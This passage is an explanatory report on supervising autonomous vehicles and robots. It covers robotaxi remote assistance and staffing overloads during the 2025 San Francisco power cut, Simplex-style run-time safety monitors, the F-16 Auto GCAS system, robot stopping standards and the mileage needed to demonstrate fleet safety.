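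The case for an on-board monitor also weakens as the car improves. Waymo's operators prevented about one contact for every 210,000 miles. An operator who covered 100 miles a shift, 250 shifts a year, would prevent one about every eight years. The operator would have to stay alert through all the shifts in between, and the Tempe operator had stopped watching the road long before that. Companies can rotate operators, limit their hours, put two people in each car and review the cabin recordings. These measures make sense while a company is testing software whose faults it doesn't know. In a large commercial fleet, on-board monitoring would require at least one employee in every car and prevent very few crashes.

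## Remote staff who assist driverless vehicles and robots

Companies that remove the operator from the car usually keep some remote staff, each of whom can help many vehicles. According to Waymo (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond when a car sends a question, and Waymo does not expect them to watch 43 cars at once, which nobody could do.

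### Advice and control

Remote assistants give advice to a vehicle that drives itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle over a communication link. The difference matters most when the link is slow or fails. A car that drives itself can brake for a cyclist while it waits for advice. If the car is driven remotely over a slow link, the driver sees the cyclist late, and the command to brake takes more time to reach the car.

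In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, was among those that replied. The table combines the replies with one-way link latencies from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | No figure |
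| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it a short way, or drive it slowly | Texas, California | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
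| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. They may take over as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 8 metres in that time at 60 miles per hour but only 1.3 metres at 10, so Tesla's limit removes most of the danger. The limit also means staff can do little more than move a stranded car out of the way.

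Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is off the road. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. In China, Baidu relies on remote drivers at a support centre in Wuhan when cars in its Apollo Go robotaxi service need help, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University.

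### From the question to the answer

Suppose a lorry is blocking a narrow street and a Waymo car has stopped behind it.

1. The car sends a question with information about the scene. The message takes about 0.15 seconds to reach an American centre.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who is certified for that kind of request. This takes almost no time if somebody is free, and has no fixed limit if nobody is.
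3. The agent studies the scene and suggests a path around the lorry. Say that this takes 5 seconds.
4. The suggestion takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car.
5. The car checks the path against its current sensor data, then follows it, delays or rejects it. If a cyclist has just entered the path, the car waits.

The whole exchange takes 5.3 seconds. I assumed 5 of those seconds, but Waymo told Markey that the average is "a matter of seconds". In most cases the car's software resolves the question before the agent answers.

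Markey's office treats Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines as a safety risk, partly because messages take two-thirds longer to arrive. That would add only 0.2 seconds to an exchange between a car and an agent, which hardly matters when the car is standing still. A better reason for concern is whether the agents know the roads where the cars drive. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a driving licence recognised there but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, and that only a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

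All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car, in an incident that the NTSB investigated, relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something its software could not interpret, which may be why it sent the question.

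### Why this help comes too late for a collision

Suppose a child runs out half a second ahead of a car while a remote agent in the United States is watching the video with a finger on a brake button. The video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the agent and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to return, which leaves the agent 0.2 seconds to react. In laboratory tests by Woods and colleagues, people needed 0.23 seconds to press a button even when they knew what was coming, so the command would arrive after the collision. For an agent in the Philippines, transmitting the video and the command would alone take the full half-second.

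A real agent would respond even later, because nobody is watching until a request arrives. Waymo told Markey that requests are not meant to help the car avoid collisions in real time, which it has to do by itself. In the Santa Monica crash, the remote assistant became involved only after the car had hit the girl.

Remote staff are useful for problems that unfold slowly enough for a person to respond. They can suggest a way around an obstacle, explain an unusual road closure or check whether a passenger has left the car. After a collision, they can talk to the police and arrange a tow. If a car blocks a street for ten minutes, remote staff can still help even if they take half a minute to answer.

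But remote assistance only works if the car's software detects a problem. A car that mistakes deep water for a wet road may drive in without requesting help. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace test operators, who sometimes notice errors the software misses. Zoox comes slightly closer to live monitoring because its staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests, but it says they are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help.

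### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of staff who are busy depends on the size of the fleet, how often each car asks for help and how long each answer takes:

**busy staff = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per answer**

Suppose 3,000 cars each send remote staff one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, about 25 people are then busy. A company needs more than 25 on duty because requests sometimes arrive in clumps, but 70 would be plenty.

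If something unusual happens and each car needs help every five minutes, the 3,000 cars send 600 requests a minute. Answering them all would take 300 people. Seventy people can answer only 140 a minute, so at first the queue grows by 460 cars a minute. It grows more slowly as more cars get stuck, because waiting cars don't send new requests. Eventually about 2,300 cars are waiting, each for about 16 minutes, and only 700 are driving.

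A staff of 70 can keep up as long as each car sends no more than about one request for help every 21 minutes. Above that rate, the delay quickly rises from seconds to minutes, even though the staff work as fast as before. Link latency does not affect this result.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how close a fleet normally is to its limit. The published figures give a rough upper bound on that rate for Waymo. Its cars drove over 4 million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could give one for about every three miles driven. The true rate must be lower, since agents take breaks and need slack for busy periods.

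### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases a car requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to proceed, and waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its service, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

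Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The company detected some dark traffic signals from noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the number of requests from cars to remote staff rose well above normal, and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to depots.

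Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car later drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the trouble caused by dark traffic signals.

If requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, that would explain why the trouble started so suddenly after a calm afternoon. If all 829 cars had requested help every five minutes, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, San Francisco alone would have kept about 83 people busy, more than the 70 Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. The cars were not all there at once and their real rate of requests is unknown, so this shows only that the overload did not require an extreme number of requests.

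#### Emergency crews and buses

The delays affected other people in the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already on the streets.

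In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one of the city's transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. A stationary car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes on its way to a call. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire engines.

Emergency services can ring a Waymo hotline when a car is in their way. Dispatchers called it 31 times that day and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and said that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its responses to the hotline as well as to the cars.

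SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. An agent may give one car a good answer that it cannot act on because the car in front is still waiting for its own.

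#### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that its staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as having lost power. Cars there then have more information about why the lights are out and send fewer requests for confirmation.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems fair, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. The company had kept a rule that suited a small fleet and had not prepared for hundreds of cars applying it at once.

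Marking a region removes some of the checks that Waymo added as a precaution. How much that matters depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait. Marking also doesn't help with other kinds of emergencies. The city had already had trouble with the hotline. On 8 June 2025 dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. At the March hearing, city supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

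### The Wuhan stoppage and other cases in 2026

The best-documented mass stoppage since then happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said in a video reported by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. Many had stopped in the middle of the road, and some passengers were stranded for hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

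Police, who were still investigating, blamed a suspected "system failure". Fortune (2026) calls the San Francisco power cut probably the closest parallel, but the two incidents seem to have had different causes. In San Francisco the cars were working, but the staff could not keep up. In Wuhan, something the whole fleet shared, such as a server or a network, probably failed, because separate faults are very unlikely to stop 100 cars on one evening. Extra staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would have been of little use in Wuhan if the failure also cut their connection to the cars. China later suspended new licences for such vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

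San Francisco had two smaller cases later in the year. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A remote agent can't recharge a car, so the company has to send someone to collect it. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

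### Sidewalk delivery robots

Small robots that deliver meals and groceries along pavements also depend on remote staff, but they travel at about walking pace. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers less than half a metre during a 0.3-second link delay, so remote control is much safer than it would be for a car.

The amount of help robots get has varied widely. At Kiwibot, whose robots delivered food around the University of California, Berkeley, workers in Colombia sent each robot new directions every five to ten seconds, the San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019. One worker could handle up to three robots. Starship Technologies, which runs one of the largest fleets, has said that its robots drive themselves 99 per cent of the time. If so, a robot needs help for 18 seconds in a half-hour trip, and one person could in theory serve 100 robots, but that person would have no spare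 time and robots would often have to wait. With 50 robots, the person would be busy about half the time.

A percentage of driving time is also a poor measure of how often people step in. Those 18 seconds could be one long intervention at a blocked pavement or six short ones at road crossings, and the six would interrupt staff much more often.

Waiting is usually safe for a robot on a wide pavement, but it can endanger people. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a student who used a wheelchair reported that a stationary Starship robot had blocked the kerb ramp while she was crossing a busy road, leaving her in the street as the lights changed. She had only seconds to get out of the traffic, so a remote worker who answered after half a minute would have been too late to help.

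### Whether better software will make these staff unnecessary

Waymo responds to concerns about staffing by saying that its cars need less help as the software improves. It told Markey that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects them to keep falling. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These figures are shares of interactions, not rates, but they suggest that engineers can remove a common reason for requests for help.

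If this continues, a fleet will need very few people on an ordinary day. But rare events can affect many vehicles at once. Suppose better software cuts requests tenfold, to one per car every ten hours, and the company expands from 3,000 cars to 30,000. At 30 seconds per answer, 25 people are still busy on average. Then a storm hits a city where 3,000 of the cars are working, and each sends a request every five minutes. The company now needs 300 people for that city alone, as many as before the software improved.

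SFMTA similarly argues that emergency planning should grow with the size of the fleet. Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its cars were still encountering situations they had no script for.

Companies have cheaper ways to prepare for a few bad evenings a year than keeping hundreds of people at their desks. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Aurora designs its lorries to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers a request. Such a manoeuvre is harder in a city, where a traffic jam may leave a car nowhere to pull over.

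When one event affects a thousand cars, many of their requests to remote staff are the same. An employee can in effect answer these all at once by marking the region as having lost power, which is far quicker than confirming each crossing separately. A mistake would affect just as many cars, but checking one decision carefully takes much less staff time than answering a thousand requests. Somebody still has to recognise what kind of emergency it is, and decide whether the cars should keep driving, before the streets are too full for them to leave.

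## Automatic safety monitors

Remote staff react too late to prevent a collision, and a person in the vehicle often does too. When an error leads to harm in a second or less, only another machine is fast enough to correct it. Engineers therefore add an automatic safety monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the main controller and overrides it when the machine is about to cross a safety limit.

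The general method is called run-time assurance because the checking happens while the machine is running. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has a main controller of any complexity, a backup controller that does something simple such as braking to a stop, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that it is very hard to prove that a neural network will always drive safely, but engineers may be able to prove the safety of a small program that only checks whether the car can still stop. That proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so they don't need to repeat it after every software update. The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

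### How the switch works

A safety monitor has to check whether the machine can still recover, because a machine can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

1. **Predict.** Many times a second, the monitor takes the main controller's latest command and calculates where the machine would be one step later if it obeyed.
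2. **Test.** The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
3. **Switch.** If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over at once, while a recovery still exists.
4. **Hand back.** The main controller gets control back when the danger is over.

In symbols, adapted from *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the command u that reaches the motors and brakes is

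**u = u₁ if φ(x, u₁) ∈ S, and u = u₂ otherwise**

where

- x is the machine's present state, such as its position and speed;
- u₁ is the main controller's command and u₂ the backup controller's;
- φ(x, u₁) is the predicted state one step later;
- S is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe.

A machine that starts inside S stays there whatever the main controller does, provided that the monitor's predictions are accurate. The monitor lets a command from the main controller through only if it predicts that the next state will also be in S. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, which by definition keeps the machine in S.

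Engineers can calculate S in advance or have the monitor simulate the recovery at every step. Calculating S in advance may be impossible for a complicated machine. Simulation is easier, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

The design also needs a rule for when to hand back control. If the main controller regains control as soon as the machine is safe, it may repeat the same bad command, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out parts. Many designs therefore continue the recovery until the machine meets a separate condition, such as standing still for a set time, or until a person has looked at the problem.

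### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The main controller has not registered the lorry and keeps ordering a steady speed. The backup controller brakes at 8 m/s², which stops the car in 25 metres. But the monitor checks only ten times a second, and the brakes take another 0.15 seconds to bite. It can safely let a command through only if

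**d ≥ v(h + δ) + v²/2b**

where d is the distance to the lorry, v the car's speed, h the time between checks, δ the delay in the brakes and b the braking. Here the limit is 20 × 0.25 + 25 = 30 metres.

When the lorry is 31 metres away, the monitor lets the command through. At the next check the lorry is 29 metres away, so the monitor switches to braking. The brakes take effect at 26 metres, and the car stops with 1 metre to spare. If the engineers had left out the monitor's delays and set the limit at 25 metres, the monitor would switch at 23 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at 32 kilometres per hour.

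A faster monitor can wait longer before it intervenes. With 100 checks a second, the limit falls from 30 metres to 28.2 metres. A wrong assumption about the brakes matters far more. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the switch at 29 metres ends in a collision at 50 kilometres per hour.

Automatic emergency braking follows much the same logic with a human driver as the main controller.

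### Why F-16 pilots needed a monitor

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the best-documented monitors, takes over from the human pilot when an F-16 fighter is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The US Air Force first tried fitting the F-16 with six different warning systems, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented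 or unconscious. Extra training did not help, and neither total nor recent flying experience affected the accident rate.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, then twice more. At about the third call, some four seconds after the first, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

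The instructor noticed the error in time and knew what to do, but could not control the student's aircraft. The student was flying it and could not hear the instructor's calls.

### Waiting until the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map using satellite navigation and inertial navigation, which tracks movement from the aircraft's own accelerations. It then scans a fan-shaped area ahead, divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each to form a simple terrain profile. The system compares this profile with the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). If any part of that path touches the profile, the system starts the recovery and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

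An early version in the 1980s measured height with a radar altimeter. The altimeter detected the ground directly below but not a mountain ahead, according to Griffin and colleagues.

The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers measured how much time was left at that point before even the best recovery would scrape the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds, reasoning that a system can't be a nuisance if it waits longer than an alert pilot would. According to Air Force Magazine, Auto GCAS acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was falling at more than 270 metres per second, or about 220 metres in 0.8 seconds.

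A warning has to come early because the pilot needs time to respond, but a machine that does the recovery itself can wait longer before intervening. In this case, the machine's fast reaction removes a task from the pilot, although engineers had to measure human judgement to learn when the machine should act.

#### Avoiding false recoveries

Griffin and colleagues list the system's three main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job, the system stays inactive. For example, Hobbs and colleagues say the system must not start a recovery during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

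The system puts preventing collisions last because it cannot prevent any if pilots switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. Pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned in training. Two arrow shapes on the display move together as a recovery approaches, so it does not surprise the pilot.

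Lyons and colleagues warn that those arrows could also tempt a pilot to fly closer to the ground than before. The interviews can't show whether pilots do this in service.

False recoveries still happen. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three in 1,000 hours flown by one squadron. Early users also complained about the system during strafing, when a pilot deliberately dives close to a target on the ground to fire at it.

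#### Aircraft and pilots saved

The system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)).

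Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would have crashed without the system, which nobody can test by reflying the sortie. That judgement is fairly safe because the system activates so late. A pilot who has less than a second left and has not begun to pull up is very unlikely to recover alone.

Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up the Taiwanese version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and the Americans released software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

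*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to get the system approved for civilian light aircraft. An experimental version caused few nuisance activations in 53 flights. Those flights totaled only 61 hours, so a false recovery as rare as the squadron's, about one in 330 hours, would probably not have occurred.

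### Protective stops and robots that can fall over

An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to manoeuvre to recover, but most factory robots can simply stop. The main international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers emergency stops, protective stops and the detection of failures in the safety functions, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A protective stop can be automatic, for example when a scanner detects somebody inside the robot's separation distance.

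A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely without power, because springs clamp its brakes shut when the current fails. Engineers can also keep the motors on while a person is nearby and have the safety system check that the arm stays still. The arm can then resume work as soon as the person leaves.

A walking robot needs power to stay upright. If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning at five degrees and topples stiffly like a pole, it hits the floor about one and a quarter seconds later, with its head moving at 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). Somebody standing beside it has less time to get clear than a surprised driver takes to brake. The falling robot can also hit someone up to 1.7 metres from its feet. The earlier worked example for a robot arm gave a separation distance of 1.23 metres, which would keep a person safe from the arm but not from the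 falling robot.

Standards are only beginning to deal with this. Most existing ones are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to IEEE (2025), an engineering association. A new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover legged and balancing machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In October 2025, Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute, still listed it as a working draft. It has since become a committee draft, a later stage but still well short of publication. It applies only to industrial workplaces closed to the public, and leaves how such robots are integrated into particular applications to a second part.

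A walking robot would stop more safely if it put both feet down, crouched or sat, and only then cut the power. To do that, it needs working motors, a charged battery and software that keeps it balanced, which may be the same software whose fault triggered the stop. The Simplex architecture relies on a backup that is simpler than the main controller, and such a backup may not exist for a walking robot.

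In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In such designs, the backup proposes a recovery, and the monitor accepts it only if a simulation shows that it ends safely. If a later proposal fails the test, the machine follows the last one that passed. Similarly, the intersection manager plans escapes before it lets a car in. A walking robot could in principle always carry a tested plan for sitting down, though the plan would be useless if the battery failed.

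### When the monitor fails together with the machine

A monitor gives its full protection only if it fails independently of the main controller. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through once in a million hours. If 5 per cent of the errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, one gets through about every 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often. Making the monitor better at catching the other errors would hardly change that figure.

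In 2023 an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds several essential systems failed, including inertial navigation and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft crashed, and investigators could not determine what caused the power loss.

Another F-16 crashed off South Korea that December after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). The pilot ejected safely. The U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* also names the pilot's disorientation as a cause in its title. A navigation failure can disorient a pilot and also disable Auto GCAS, the system meant to rescue disoriented pilots, because Auto GCAS needs to know where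 the aircraft is. The Air Force responded with more training in recognising faulty instruments and is trying to limit the effects of power fluctuations.

A car's safety monitor can't catch the main system's perception mistakes if it uses that system's list of detected objects. In the Tempe crash, such a monitor would have received the same wrong predictions as Uber's planner. Volvo's emergency braking system had its own radar, but Uber had switched the system off to avoid interference. Separate sensors cost more and can interfere with each other, but without them a monitor can catch only planning mistakes.

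### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it has no information about other aircraft. Midair collisions cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, and the system could cause one by pulling up to avoid a hill.

Burns's team built a second system for this, with nine possible manoeuvres instead of one, and then combined the two. When avoiding another aircraft, the combined system rejects any manoeuvre that would fly the plane into the ground. It passed its flight tests in 2017, but the Air Force Research Laboratory later reported that it still lacked a data link between aircraft suitable for use in service.

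Each hazard added to a monitor also makes it more complex, which weakens the reason for having one. Engineers can build a separate monitor for each hazard, but then the system needs a way to choose when two monitors would trigger different manoeuvres. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft might then enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

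### Checking that the monitor still works

A monitor that hardly ever acts looks the same whether it is working or broken. Bainbridge made this point about alarms, and it also applies to the F-16 system. Lockheed Martin counted more than 600 American F-16s with the system, which saved ten aircraft in about its first six years. That is roughly one save for every few hundred years of service by a single aircraft, so no pilot would learn from experience that the system had stopped working.

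Software can do part of the checking. Auto GCAS has programs that test its components and the data they supply, and block the recovery if something has failed. Without these programs, a navigation fault might make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But blocking the recovery leaves the pilot unprotected until somebody repairs the fault. Technicians at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico were servicing the system's components in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). People also have to keep the terrain database accurate, because a correct calculation based on a wrong map can still end in a crash.

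### What people decide, and when

The recovery itself takes place without human help, but people make a series of decisions around it:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards to check, and what takes priority over a recovery | Engineers and the air force | During design |
| How late to act | Engineers, using test pilots' judgements | During design |
| Which manoeuvre to use | Engineers | During design |
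| Normal safety margin, or a smaller one for low flying | Pilot | Before or during the flight |
| Whether to start a recovery by hand, interrupt one or switch the system off | Pilot | During the flight |
| Whether to change the margins | Engineers, using recordings of each recovery | After flights |

A conscious pilot can also help. The first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick and recovered at 7 g instead of 5 g.

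The hardest of these decisions is whether to let people override the monitor. A disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is level, and could cancel a correct recovery. British nuclear inspectors expect designs to prevent operators from cancelling a reactor safety system's correct actions. An unnecessary reactor shutdown usually costs money, while an unnecessary pull-up may expose a fighter to enemy fire or break up an attack, so the two industries have reason to choose differently. If a delivery robot can simply stand still, there is little reason to let anyone cancel a stop remotely before checking what caused it. An unnecessary stop by a car on a motorway can kill the people behind, so a driver who is awake and watching should probably be able to cancel it.

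## Approval, incident reporting and the power to stop a fleet

An automatic safety monitor protects one machine and has about a second to act. A software fault can recur for weeks in every vehicle that runs the same release, so engineers and officials have time to correct it, but only if they hear about the first incidents and have the power to respond.

Before a service opens, the company presents evidence that its vehicles are safe, and an authority may grant a permit that limits the roads, hours or weather in which they can drive. Once the vehicles are in service, recorders store what each one detected and did, the company reports crashes, and regulators investigate. The company can recall defective software, usually by sending a wireless update, and the authority can suspend the permit.

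Limiting where vehicles drive can also give a company time to develop a repair. In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its vehicles entered closed motorway lanes 11 times. The company had no final fix, so it kept the cars off motorways in the meantime, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

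The most direct evidence of safety is a long record of driving without a death. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below r. The distance is

**miles needed ≈ 3/r**

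American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

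Waymo's fleet is much larger. At its February 2026 pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in June and reached about 370 million by early December.

However, the formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's software did not cause that death, but it still counts in this comparison because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths that blameless drivers could not prevent. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

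Even then, the fleet would have shown only that it was no worse than the average for all American roads. City streets have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so a fair target for a robotaxi would be stricter and take longer to test. Injuries are far more common than deaths, which is why Waymo could compare injury rates much sooner.

Software updates make the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a company replaces each release after eight weeks, during which its fleet drives 32 million miles. A release as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 70 per cent chance of completing those miles without a death, so no release would be in use long enough for its death record to show that it was safe.

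Miles driven on earlier versions are still some evidence of a new version's safety, because most of the software and sensors stay the same and engineers can replay old recordings through the new version. The strength of that evidence depends on what has changed. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and a release the following month introduced a fault that its cars had not shown before.

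### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo explained this in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Tests of either feature alone might not have revealed the fault.

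| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident: a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
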